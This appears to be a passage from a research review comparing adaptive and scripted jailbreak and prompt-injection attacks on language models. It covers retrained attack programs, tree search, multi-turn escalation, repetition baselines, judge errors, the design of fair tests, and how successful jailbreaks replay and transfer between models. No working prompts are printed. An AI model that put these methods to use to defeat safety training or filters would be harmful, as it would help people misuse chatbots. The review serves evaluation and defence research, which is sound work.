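Programs trained only on Llama succeeded no more than 19.5% of the time against the newer models GPT-oss-120B, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on either list and with either judge. Feng and colleagues therefore retrained SEMA, SEMA-Auto and TRACE separately against each of these models and against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Retraining raised the success rate far more than reading the chatbot's replies did. On GPT-5.4, the AdvBench success rate of SEMA, the script-writer, rose by about 62 points, from 9.0% to 70.6%, after it practised on that model. SEMA-Auto, the adaptive program, reached 76.9% after retraining, about 6 points higher than SEMA.

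Against GPT-6 Astra, SEMA-Auto succeeded on 61.0% of AdvBench requests and SEMA on 59.8%. The difference, about six requests out of 520, could easily be chance. On HarmBench, which neither program had practised on, SEMA-Auto led by 38.4% to 26.4%, but the size of this lead depends on the judge. When the researchers scored each list with the judge they had used for the other, SEMA-Auto led by only 18.9% to 17.6% on HarmBench, and SEMA led by 64.2% to 63.1% on AdvBench. TRACE, which reads replies and also practised on GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on only 4.2% of AdvBench requests and 3.8% of HarmBench requests under the original judges. No untrained program, open-loop or adaptive, exceeded 6.3%.

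These figures show that a well-trained script can do roughly as well as a well-trained adaptive attacker against a leading model, but not that a typical user could get a harmful answer from GPT-6 Astra on the first attempt three times in five. Retraining SEMA-Auto took tens of thousands of practice conversations, which monitoring or account bans could interrupt. The reported budget of one attempt per request does not include those conversations.

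### Templates, persuasion and search on Claude models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. A language model generated the attacks, with access only to the text the target returned. Five judge models from different companies reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted one only if at least four judges rated the reply harmful.

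Two of the attacks were open-loop. One put each request into six fixed templates, and the other rewrote it once to make it more persuasive. In the adaptive attacks, the program used the target's replies to revise its messages. It either refined a message repeatedly or searched a tree of alternatives for up to three rounds, dropping the weak ones.

The templates succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Franco did not run them on Fable 5.1. Tree search was the most successful attack on all three models, at 8.5% on Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1. Repeated refinement reached 7.7% on Opus 4.8 and 4.7% on Fable 5, but those runs covered only some of the requests.

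On Opus 4.8, tree search's success rate per request was at least eight times that of the templates. The templates produced 80 confirmed successes, so they worked on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%. Comparing the two original success rates directly gives a ratio of about fifty, but the template rate is a share of attempts, with six attempts per request, while the search rate is a share of requests. The difference also partly reflects the quality of the messages, because the templates are old and well known, and developers have had time to train their models against them.

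One-shot persuasion is the more informative comparison because, like tree search, it has a language model write new text, but the model doesn't read the replies. It succeeded on 3.0% of requests against Opus 4.8, 0.4% against Fable 5 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1. Tree search succeeded nearly three times as often as persuasion on Opus 4.8 and twelve times as often on Fable 5, but only slightly more often on Fable 5.1. An evaluator who assumed that the benefit of adapting measured on Fable 5 would hold for the next release would have greatly overestimated it.

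The releases are harder to compare because Franco ran the Fable 5.1 tests some months later with a newer attacking model, which may have written better persuasive messages. This matters less when comparing persuasion with tree search on Fable 5.1, since the newer model carried out both. Tree search had feedback and several tries per request, but it still gained only about one point.

Success rates also depended on how often the target replied at all. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. When the target replied, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8, so most of Fable 5's apparent advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search came from empty responses. These still protect against misuse, since they give an abuser nothing. Even when Fable 5 replied, persuasion succeeded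 only 0.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

Franco tested the models through an API, without the system prompts, output filters or monitoring that a finished product might have. The rates measure the models' own resistance, and a deployed service could resist more attacks.

### Fifteen tries against a defender with no memory

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) examines the difference between an attacker's first try and a long series of tries. It is a benchmark of 21 scenarios, presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In each scenario, an AI agent does a routine job, such as drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker controls some of the text the agent reads. The attacker wins if a program detects a forbidden output from the agent, such as a stored password or an approval it should have withheld. Most of the scenarios are closer to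 prompt injection than to jailbreaks, so the results bear only indirectly on chatbot misuse.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender. Each pairing had five runs per scenario, for 945 runs in all. A run ended at the first success or after 15 rounds. The attacker kept its earlier messages, the defender's replies and feedback from the scoring program, so it could adapt between rounds. The defender started each round with no memory of earlier ones, so each round was a separate single-turn attempt.

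In the first round, the attackers won 0% to 1% of runs, depending on the defender. Over 15 rounds they won 8.3% to 19.0%, according to the conference abstract by Jain and colleagues. The full paper gives slightly lower rates of 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. Pooled over all three defenders, the attackers had won 0.3% of runs after one round, 5.1% after five, 9.0% after ten and 11.4% after 15. The share was still rising when the runs ended.

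An attacker in round 15 has had more tries as well as more feedback. To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios, giving every attacker up to 15 tries. Attackers that could see their earlier messages and the replies won 13 of 36 runs, while those that could see neither won none. The sample is small, but chance alone would very rarely produce such a difference.

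The defender's lack of memory also raised the success rate. In another experiment on three scenarios, with Opus as the attacker, the success rate was 57% when the defender started afresh each round and 31% when it could see the earlier rounds. It fell to 15% when the researchers also rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation. The headline rates therefore apply to an attacker who opens a new conversation after every failure, and they probably overstate how often the same attacker would succeed by persisting in one conversation.

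The results also depend on which model attacks. Across all defenders, Opus succeeded in 16.8% of its runs as attacker, Gemini in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%, although all three could adapt and had the same budget. As in *MetaPI*, a low rate may partly reflect the attacking model's own refusals.

### Ten tries against layered defences

Another test, published in November 2026, found that an adaptive attacker had a large advantage, mostly because of extra tries. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* compared four set-ups on two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first had no added defence. The second appended a reminder to behave safely, and the third, called spotlighting, marked the user's message as data to read rather than instructions to follow. The fourth, the layered defence, combined both measures and had the model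 review its own answer before releasing it.

In the static test, the researchers sent each of 300 HarmBench prompts once. In the adaptive test, a third small model had up to ten tries at each request and could read the replies. The same classifier scored the results of both tests.

| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, static | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
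| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Attacks succeeded least often against the layered defence throughout, but on Qwen the adaptive attacker still defeated it on nearly half of the requests. A developer who relied on the static test could also choose a weaker defence. On Llama, the reminder and spotlighting looked equally good against fixed prompts, but spotlighting failed almost twice as often as the reminder under adaptive attack.

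The researchers then repeated the Qwen test on 100 requests with the replies hidden. The attacker learned only that each try had failed, so it was effectively open-loop. With no defence, it succeeded on 70 requests, compared with 72 for the attacker that could read the replies and 33 for the fixed prompts. With the layered defence, the three figures were 41, 48 and 11. Neither difference between hidden and visible replies was statistically significant, but a sample of 100 could easily miss a real advantage of a few percentage points.

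Jain and colleagues' control suggested the opposite, since their attackers won nothing without a record of earlier rounds. Attackers in the *Adaptive Adversaries* control could not see their own earlier messages, so they had no way to avoid repeating themselves. The attacker in the layered-defence control could not see the target's replies but apparently kept its own messages, which would let it try something new each time. Some of the apparent benefit of learning from the target may therefore come from attackers remembering what they have already tried.

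The targets were also very different. Undefended Qwen complied with about a third of the requests with a single fixed prompt, so a few varied attempts were bound to succeed on many more. The agents in *Adaptive Adversaries* almost never failed in the first round, which left more room for feedback to matter. Neither control tested a current chatbot on ordinary harmful requests, the case most relevant to misuse.

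### Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests

The widest gap comes from a study by Cisco, which sells AI security products. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) used Cisco's own testing product on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. Single-turn attacks succeeded 13.1% of the time on average, and multi-turn attacks 64.2%. Multi-turn rates ranged from 25.9% on Google's Gemma 3 1B to 92.8% on Mistral Large 2. The difference between single-turn and multi-turn rates was largest on Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, at 73.5 percentage points.

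The Cisco team describes this as a two-fold to ten-fold increase, but its results show increases of 1.7-fold to 8.5-fold. The paper also recommends buying the kind of protection that Cisco sells. These are reasons to rely on the measured success rates rather than the team's summary of them, but they don't make the measurements wrong. Other researchers have also found small open-weight models easy to jailbreak.

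A more serious problem is that the comparison changes turns, tries and adaptivity together. In the single-turn test, the researchers sent each model 1,024 separate prompts and judged its immediate replies. In the multi-turn test, an attacking model steered a conversation towards forbidden content. A longer conversation lets the attacker build up context, though a script could do that too. It also produces more replies that might contain something harmful, and it lets the attacker respond to refusals. Any of these could raise the success rate, and the Cisco figures don't separate their effects. A fair test of adaptivity would need a third condition, in which the attacker sends scripts of the same length and ignores the replies. SEMA's results suggest that good scripts might close much of the gap in success rates.

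Chang and colleagues also cite *The Attacker Moves Second* as showing that "adaptive multi-turn strategies" defeat defences that stop single-turn attacks. The search attacks in that study improved their messages over hundreds of queries. This is learning between attempts, which does not require a long conversation.

### The comparisons side by side

In the table below, the "less adaptive" column gives the result for a script, a fixed prompt, a first try, or an attacker that could not see the replies. The last column lists the main things that changed besides access to the replies.

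| Comparison | Less adaptive | More adaptive | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues: SEMA and SEMA-Auto, five models, AdvBench | 74.5% | 82.6% | Attacker's underlying model, number of turns |
| The same, HarmBench | 67.4% | 82.2% | As above |
| The same, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AdvBench | 54.8% | 76.0% | As above |
| The same, GPT-6 Astra, AdvBench | 59.8% | 61.0% | Number of turns, training method |
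| The same, GPT-6 Astra, HarmBench | 26.4% | 38.4% | Number of turns, training method |
| Franco: templates and tree search, Opus 4.8 | At most 1.0% | 8.5% | Tries, quality of the messages |
| Franco: persuasion and tree search, Opus 4.8 | 3.0% | 8.5% | Tries, way of writing messages |
| The same, Fable 5 | 0.4% | 5.0% | As above |
| The same, Fable 5.1 | 7.6% | 8.8% | As above |
| Jain and colleagues: first round and 15 rounds | 0–1% | 8.3–19.0% | Tries |
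| Jain and colleagues: 15 tries without and with a record | 0 of 36 | 13 of 36 | Sight of the attacker's own earlier messages |
| *Layered Input-Output Defense*: Qwen, four set-ups | 9.7–34.0% | 45.0–74.3% | Tries, source of the messages |
| The same, Llama, four set-ups | 4.0–21.7% | 11.7–47.7% | As above |
| The same, Qwen with no defence, replies hidden and shown | 70% | 72% | Nothing intended |
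| The same, Qwen with the layered defence, replies hidden and shown | 41% | 48% | Nothing intended |
| Chang and colleagues: one turn and several turns, eight models | 13.1% | 64.2% | Turns, tries, probably the messages |

The size of the advantage also depends on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the pooled success rate rose 36-fold between the first round and the fifteenth, but only by 11 percentage points. On undefended Qwen, the adaptive rate was just over twice the static one, a difference of 40 points. A high starting rate limits the possible ratio, since no attacker can succeed more than 100% of the time. SEMA succeeded on 74.5% of AdvBench requests, so even a perfect adaptive attacker could do only 1.34 times as well. A developer who has measured only the open-loop rate therefore cannot estimate the adaptive rate by multiplying by a standard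 factor.

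## How much of the gap comes from extra tries and lenient scoring?

Most of the comparisons above gave the adaptive attacker more tries than the open-loop one. An attacker who adapts over ten rounds has ten chances to succeed, and some could work by luck. A judge who scores more replies is also more likely to mark a harmless one as harmful. Both effects can raise the adaptive attacker's measured success rate even if reading the replies didn't help.

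### Independent repetition as a baseline

Extra tries raise an attacker's chance of success even if the attacker learns nothing from them. If each of $T$ independent attempts works with probability $p$, the chance that at least one works is $1-(1-p)^T$. At $p$ = 0.2 and $T$ = 10, that is about 89%. A tester who sees cumulative success rise from 20% in the first round to 89% by the tenth therefore can't conclude from the rise alone that the attacker is learning.

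*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its attack program succeeded 35% of the time in a single turn and 86% in five turns, and attributes the improvement to adapting. But five independent tries at 35% each would succeed at least once about 88% of the time without any adapting. That figure assumes that all requests are equally difficult. Repetition helps less when some requests almost never work, so the true success rate for five independent tries was probably lower. Without measuring that rate, nobody can tell how much of the 51-point rise came from adapting.

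Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B. The newer method succeeded on 89% of requests and the older one on 31%. But the newer method could pick the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the older one had only one reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

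Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with settings that made its replies vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% with about as many tries, although with a different judge. Some of the 160 requests were barely harmful, including the political ones discussed earlier, so 83% overstates the danger. Still, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, anyone who proposes a new jailbreak and counts the best of many tries should first show that it beats repeating the unaltered request.

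Extra tries also raise attack success against recent models. SEMA succeeded on 26.4% of HarmBench requests against GPT-6 Astra with one script. In a separate run, Feng and colleagues gave SEMA ten independent attempts, and it succeeded on 67.9%. That 41.5-point rise is more than three times SEMA-Auto's 12-point lead over SEMA in the single-attempt test.

### Repeating and adapting against Gemini

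Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared an adaptive attacker directly with independent repetition. Their team at Google DeepMind was developing probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To test its defences, the team had a language model act as the attacker and rewrite each of 100 harmful requests over up to ten rounds. After each round, the attacker learned whether its message had got past the monitor and whether the target's reply was harmful, which is more than an ordinary user learns from a refusal. The researchers ran this procedure 20 times for each request.

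An attack succeeded only if it got past the monitor and an automatic judge found the reply at least as harmful as the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. An attacker therefore could not succeed by softening the request until it was harmless.

If $M$ of the 20 first attempts at a request succeeded, the researchers estimated that $T$ independent repetitions would succeed with probability

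$$1-\left(1-\frac{M}{20}\right)^T.$$

They calculated this separately for each request, so they did not have to assume that all requests were equally difficult. When they added up the results, repetition beat the adaptive attacker at every $T$ above 1.

If anything, the estimate slightly understated how much repetition helps. A request that works 2% of the time will fail in all 20 first attempts about two times in three. The formula then puts the chance of success from repeated tries at zero, although ten real tries would succeed at least once 18% of the time. Overestimates in other cases only partly offset this.

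The researchers next used AlphaEvolve, an automated system for improving programs, on the attacker's instructions. The attacker's success rate in a single round rose from 20% to 26%, but repetition still beat adapting at every $T$ above 1. They also tried letting the attacker see three random successful and failed attacks from other runs on earlier rounds. Adapting then did better than repetition, but by a negligible margin, and the test became much more complex and expensive. They used a single round for their main results.

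The best adaptive attacker would do at least as well as repetition, so this program must have used the feedback badly. It may have kept revising poor messages in later rounds when a new idea would have been more likely to work, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Kramár and colleagues note that their result does not contradict an earlier paper by Chao and colleagues on iterative attacks, because that paper did not include a repetition baseline.

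The result may not hold where first attempts rarely work. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, attackers won 0.3% of runs in the first round. After 15 rounds, independent attempts at that rate would have won less than 5% of runs, while the adaptive attackers won 11.4%. A stronger model might also identify why a message failed and improve its next attempt.

People might do so too, but Kramár and colleagues tested no human attackers. *M2S* (2025) cites 2024 work in which people holding long conversations succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, against defences that had kept the success rate of automated single-message attacks below 10%. The people had more turns and more skill, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of reading replies either.

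A success on the tenth repetition counts as much toward misuse risk as one achieved through careful adaptation. The distinction between repetition and adaptation matters more for choosing safeguards. Account bans and limits on attempts can stop both kinds of attacker, whereas less revealing refusals hinder only an attacker who reads them. Kramár and colleagues also warn against safeguards whose decisions are partly random, because an attacker can repeat a message until it is allowed.

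### Successes in the first round

An attacker cannot succeed in the first round by adapting, because it has not yet seen a reply. Later successes could come from adapting or from extra tries. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) recorded when each success occurred in 15 conversations. An attack program pursued five harmful goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with up to ten rounds per conversation. It could read the replies but not the judges' scores. The same three models judged the replies, and an attack counted as successful if at least two of them rated a reply as specific and mostly usable.

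Four conversations ended in success, three of them in the first round. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused in the first round and complied in the second, after the attacker reworded the request. Adapting can therefore explain at most one of the four successes. In the other 11 conversations, the chatbots tended to settle into refusing as the rounds went on.

Repetition does not explain these results well. Three of the 15 first attempts succeeded, and at that 20% rate, ten independent tries would produce at least one success in about 13 of 15 conversations. Some goals were probably much harder than others, and each chatbot's earlier refusals stayed in its context, so later rounds were not independent tries. Ten turns in one conversation may therefore help an attacker much less than ten new conversations would.

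Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges that the sample is too small to establish a success rate for any of the models, since each goal had only one conversation per chatbot. The attacker had also trained on single messages, so it may have been poor at using later rounds. It refused to write an attack three times, all against Gemini, and in longer preliminary runs it drifted into friendly conversation and stopped pursuing its goal.

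### Smaller budgets and stricter judges

MT-JailBench is a larger test of how budgets and judges affect success rates. Zhang and colleagues ran five published attack programs on 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models. Every program used the same language model to write its messages, and none could see the target's internal workings or system prompt.

With the larger budget, each program could send up to 50 messages per request, including retries, and ActorBreaker and XTeaming could start again with a new plan after a failure. The smaller budget allowed ten messages and no restarts. Conversations could last up to five turns under both budgets. Zhang and colleagues first scored each program with its own judge, then counted a success only if three judges agreed. The table gives the success rates against GPT-4o.

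| Attack program | When it writes its messages | 50 messages, own judge | 10 messages, own judge | 50 messages, three judges | 10 messages, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | During the conversation | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| XTeaming | During the conversation | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| CoA | Beforehand, with revisions | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | Beforehand, with revisions | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
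| FITD | Beforehand, with revisions | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

Under its own judge, ActorBreaker fell by 34 points when the budget shrank, because it could no longer switch to a new plan after a failure. XTeaming also lost its restarts and fell by 16 points. Crescendo rose slightly, probably by chance. The budget mattered more against GPT-5, where CoA fell from 81.1% to 45.9% and XTeaming from 56.6% to 31.8%.

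Changing the judge had an even larger effect on some programs. FITD's success rate against GPT-4o fell by 69 percentage points when all three judges had to agree. FITD's own judge was unusually lenient. When Zhang and colleagues used CoA's judge alone, the success rate was less than half as high. They suggest that a judge designed alongside an attack can become overfitted to it, accepting the kind of reply the attack tends to produce.

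The three-judge figures may understate what programs that worked with a lenient judge could achieve. Such a program stops when its own judge marks a reply as a success, even if a stricter judge would have rejected it. Guided by a stricter one, FITD might have used its remaining messages to get a reply that all three judges accepted. The 69-point drop therefore combines false successes with attacks that ended too early.

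With both controls in place, the two programs that write their messages during the conversation ranked ahead of the others on every target. Crescendo led on GPT-4o and both Llama models, and XTeaming led on GPT-5. The ranking on GPT-5 changed almost completely. Under the original conditions, CoA led with 81.1% and Crescendo came last with 24.1%. With ten messages and three judges, XTeaming had 25.2%, Crescendo 18.3% and CoA 11.3%.

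This ranking is some evidence that reading replies helps, but it doesn't compare adaptive attackers with open-loop ones. Zhang and colleagues classify CoA, ActorBreaker and FITD as "offline" because they plan their messages beforehand, but all three are partly adaptive, since they revise those plans when the target refuses or a message goes badly. The programs also give the message-writing model different instructions, so the top-ranked ones may have done better because they write better messages.

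To find out which parts of the programs mattered, Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's components one at a time and tested each version on GPT-4o. Replacing the component that writes the messages reduced success substantially. Changing how the program revised failed messages or decided when to retry had a smaller effect. They suggest that Crescendo and XTeaming may lead because they make better use of the target's replies, but they did not test this by hiding the replies.

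Another of their experiments suggests that repetition matters. They compared how two methods write messages. Crescendo uses one fixed strategy with random variation, while XTeaming begins each run with a different prepared strategy. Over up to 15 runs, the two reached similar success rates, though Crescendo's rose faster at first. Both read replies within each run, but random variation between runs worked about as well as deliberately changing the plan.

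### How judging errors accumulate

Extra tries increase false successes as well as real ones. Suppose a chatbot never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of its replies. If these errors are independent, an attacker with $T$ tries will have a measured success rate of

$$1-(1-f)^T.$$

If a judge wrongly marks 2% of a safe chatbot's replies as harmful, the measured attack success rate is 2% with one try, 18% with ten, and 64% with 50. A judge that seems accurate enough for single messages can therefore make a safe chatbot look dangerous in a long attack.

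An adaptive program that stops as soon as its helper judge accepts a reply can stop because the judge made a mistake. To measure how stable such judges' decisions are, Feng and colleagues collected conversations that Crescendo and XTeaming had ended as successes and sent the same replies to the same judges again. Crescendo's judge accepted the replies again 82.8% of the time, and XTeaming's did so 92.0% of the time. The replies that Crescendo's judge rejected on the second pass had originally scored at least 80 out of 100, but 71% of them scored zero when judged again.

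A judge can be consistent and still disagree with other judges. TRACE and another adaptive program, TROJail, stop when a particular classifier labels a reply a success. Feng and colleagues gave the final replies to a different judge, which accepted 61.6% of TRACE's apparent successes and 51.6% of TROJail's. Either judge could be wrong where the two disagree, but a tester who also used the programs' own classifier for the final score would not have seen the disagreement.

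*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with people. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 replies. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four commonly used judges did only slightly better than chance.

For that finding, the researchers asked people to label only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the finding does not mean that judges are wrong about half of all replies. But the remaining replies are the kind counted in a published success rate, so errors on them matter a great deal.

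The audit also found that these errors inflated success rates most for attacks with many tries. One attack, which made up to 10,000 randomly varied tries per request, had the highest success rate of all the attacks in one comparison before correction and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its reported successes that people confirm. For example, a measured rate of 60% with a precision of 40% becomes 24%.

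Using several judges helps less than one might expect. For some requests in the audit, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. MT-JailBench's three judges could share errors too, since all three were the same GPT-4o model with different instructions. The audit recommends collecting several apparently harmful replies to each request before concluding that the attack worked, instead of stopping at the first.

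### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test of adapting would compare several conditions, or arms, with the same requests, target, underlying attacker model and number of calls to the target. The attacker's instructions and training would be equally good for each way of attacking. The table shows four arms for an attacker with ten calls.

| Arm | What the attacker does | What the arm helps to measure |
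|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Makes ten fresh attempts with no record of earlier ones | The gain from extra tries alone |
| Hidden replies | Sees its own earlier messages but not the replies | The gain from avoiding messages it has already tried |
| Adaptive | Sees its earlier messages and the replies | The gain from reading replies |
| Replay | Sends the messages from an adaptive attack again, unchanged | Whether those messages still work without anyone reading the new replies |

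The gap between the adaptive and hidden-replies arms is the best estimate of how much that attacker gains from reading the replies. None of the studies described so far ran all four arms. Kramár and colleagues compared adaptation with repetition, and the layered-defence experiment compared visible replies with hidden ones.

The replay arm should include failed adaptive attacks as well as successful ones. The successful attacks will have been partly lucky, so they would do worse on a second run even if reading the replies hadn't helped the attacker. With the failures included, luck is as likely to help the replays as it was to help the original attacks.

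Every message that reaches the target should count towards the budget, including retries and messages that the attacker later discards. Feng and colleagues point out that CoA deletes some turns during an attack, so its reported average of 2.7 turns is much lower than the actual number. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), which introduced TRACE, does better by limiting multi-turn attackers to five turns and giving single-message attackers roughly as many calls to the target. But the attackers were different programs, so equal budgets could not isolate the effect of adapting.

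Equal budgets can also favour one attacker. When Feng and colleagues counted a harmful reply in any of the first three turns as a success, SEMA-Auto led SEMA by 85.1% to 82.2% on AdvBench and by 86.2% to 75.3% on HarmBench. But SEMA had been trained to succeed at the end of a seven-message script, so the three-turn limit cut its attack short. A fairer test would train or instruct both attackers for the budget they will have.

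The arms should also treat the target's memory the same way. If the repetition arm starts a new conversation for every try, the adaptive arm should too. A tester interested in long conversations could give every arm one ten-turn conversation, but the repetition formula would no longer apply, because the chatbot could react to its own earlier refusals.

A judge that no attacker has consulted or trained against should score the replies from all arms, with the arm labels hidden. People should then check a sample from each arm, since the judge may make more mistakes with one kind of attack than another. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack method.

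The test would also need about 800 requests in each arm if the two arms used different requests. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 41% and 48%, the gap in the layered-defence experiment, at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both arms the same requests and running each request several times, as Kramár and colleagues did, could considerably reduce the number of requests needed.

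## Can an attack found by adapting be reused as a script?

When an adaptive attack succeeds, the attacker has a list of messages that worked. Other people can send the same messages without reading the replies, so one skilled adaptive attacker can supply many open-loop attackers with a script. Antipov (July 2026) reported in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* that a hacker had turned a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude into a commercial service, and that other cybercriminals had begun testing the method and passing it on. Customers of such a service need little skill as long as the jailbreak still works.

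*Replay* means sending the same messages to the same model again, and *transfer* means sending them to a different model. A *universal jailbreak* is one method that works for many harmful requests. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a jailbreak message into a payload, which is the harmful request, and an exploit, which is the text that gets the model to answer it. Someone reusing a universal jailbreak keeps the exploit and changes the payload. A conversation written for one request may work reliably when replayed but be useless for a different one.

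### Scale AI's human study

In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues published *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* with a large collection of jailbreaks that people had found by adapting. Their team at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, asked experienced testers to attack four defences for Llama 3 8B, using 240 HarmBench requests. The testers worked in an ordinary chat window and saw only the replies. Up to three people tried each request independently, with 30 minutes each. An attack counted as a success only if the tester, a second person and a GPT-4o classifier all agreed that the reply was harmful.

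| Defence | Human testers | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (from its developers' own tests) |

Each automated attack used a single message, while about 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. Because of this and other differences, Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly.

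Successful attacks took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Harder targets took longer. In a separate experiment, testers spent 240 hours trying to recover biological knowledge from a model whose developers had trained it to forget such material, and they succeeded on 51.2% of 43 questions. Someone who copied their attacks could skip nearly all of that work.

The team then released 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, an average of about 5.4 each. They left out sensitive material and all the models' replies. Anyone who downloads the collection therefore gets fixed scripts, although the testers wrote most of the prompts in response to something the model had said.

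### The same conversations as single messages

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, sent the 537 conversations to four other models. They also converted each conversation into three single-message versions and sent those. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each final reply from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.25 or more as a success.

| Target | Original conversation | Single message, range of three versions | Best of the three versions |
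|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |

The original conversations therefore transferred well to the new models, although nobody had adjusted them. The transfer may have been easier than usual because the testers had written the messages to defeat added defences, which the four new targets lacked. The study also didn't measure how often the plain harmful requests would have worked on these models.

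Ha and colleagues emphasise the last column, where conversion raised the success rate by 3.6 to 17.5 percentage points. But those figures compare three tries after conversion with only one try of the original conversation. When each version is compared separately, conversion consistently raised the success rate on Mistral, consistently lowered it on Llama, and had mixed results on the two OpenAI models.

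Some of the single messages' successes were also milder. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the original conversations drew a reply with the maximum harmfulness score, compared with 15.6–22.9% of the single messages. A separate safety filter, Llama Guard 3, passed 66.1% of the conversations and 56.6–58.5% of the single messages. The paper describes the single messages as better at getting past filters, but this is true only when counting the best of three.

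Even with these corrections, most of the converted attacks worked. The testers had needed the replies to find a successful approach, but copiers could often use it without the replies or even the separate turns. A developer therefore can't assume that an attack found in a long conversation will work only in long conversations.

### Replaying an attack on the same model

A copied attack can fail even on the model it first worked against. Jain and colleagues tested this with their benchmark of AI agents doing office tasks. They replayed the message sequences from 62 successful adaptive attacks, running each sequence three times on each of three models. As in the original attacks, every message opened a new conversation, and a trial ended at the first success. On the model originally attacked, the copies succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%).

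One reason for the failures is luck, since the researchers replayed only attacks that had succeeded the first time.

A scripted attack can also fail because of a small change outside the conversation, such as a new date. The hidden instructions of many chatbots include the current date, which the software fills in automatically. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) collected 786 jailbreaks that had worked on the small model Llama 3.2 3B. They turned off the random variation in its replies, and all 786 worked again with the original date. They then changed only the date, trying eight random dates between 2024 and 2026, and between 67.9% and 84.9% of the jailbreaks still worked, depending on the date.

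This fragility protects less than it might seem to, because about 54% of the jailbreaks failed on at least one of the eight dates but only 2.5% failed on all of them. Someone whose copied script fails one day could send it again on another. For the same reason, a tester who sends a stored jailbreak once and gets a refusal can't conclude that anybody has fixed the problem.

### Moving an attack to another model

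When Jain and colleagues sent the 62 sequences to the two models that the attacker had *not* faced, only 44 of 372 trials succeeded, or 11.8%. The average hides a large difference between pairs of models:

| Attack found against | Sent to Claude Opus 4.6 | Sent to GPT-5.4 | Sent to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 69% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 5% | 74% |

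Attacks on GPT-5.4 worked about as well on Gemini, but few attacks on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4. This may partly be because Gemini was the weakest of the three defenders in the main experiment, and an attack that beats a stronger model may also beat a weaker one. The 72% figure comes from only 12 attacks, though, and without that pairing the transfer rate falls to 5%. These were also agent tasks, in which success often depended on one model's particular weakness, such as accepting forged authority, so requests for harmful advice might transfer differently.

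Feng and colleagues found that most SEMA scripts that succeeded on one model also succeeded on another. Across six combinations of models and request lists, the transfer rate ranged from 78.0% to 92.6%. The highest rate was for AdvBench scripts transferred from Qwen2.5 3B to GPT-4.1 mini.

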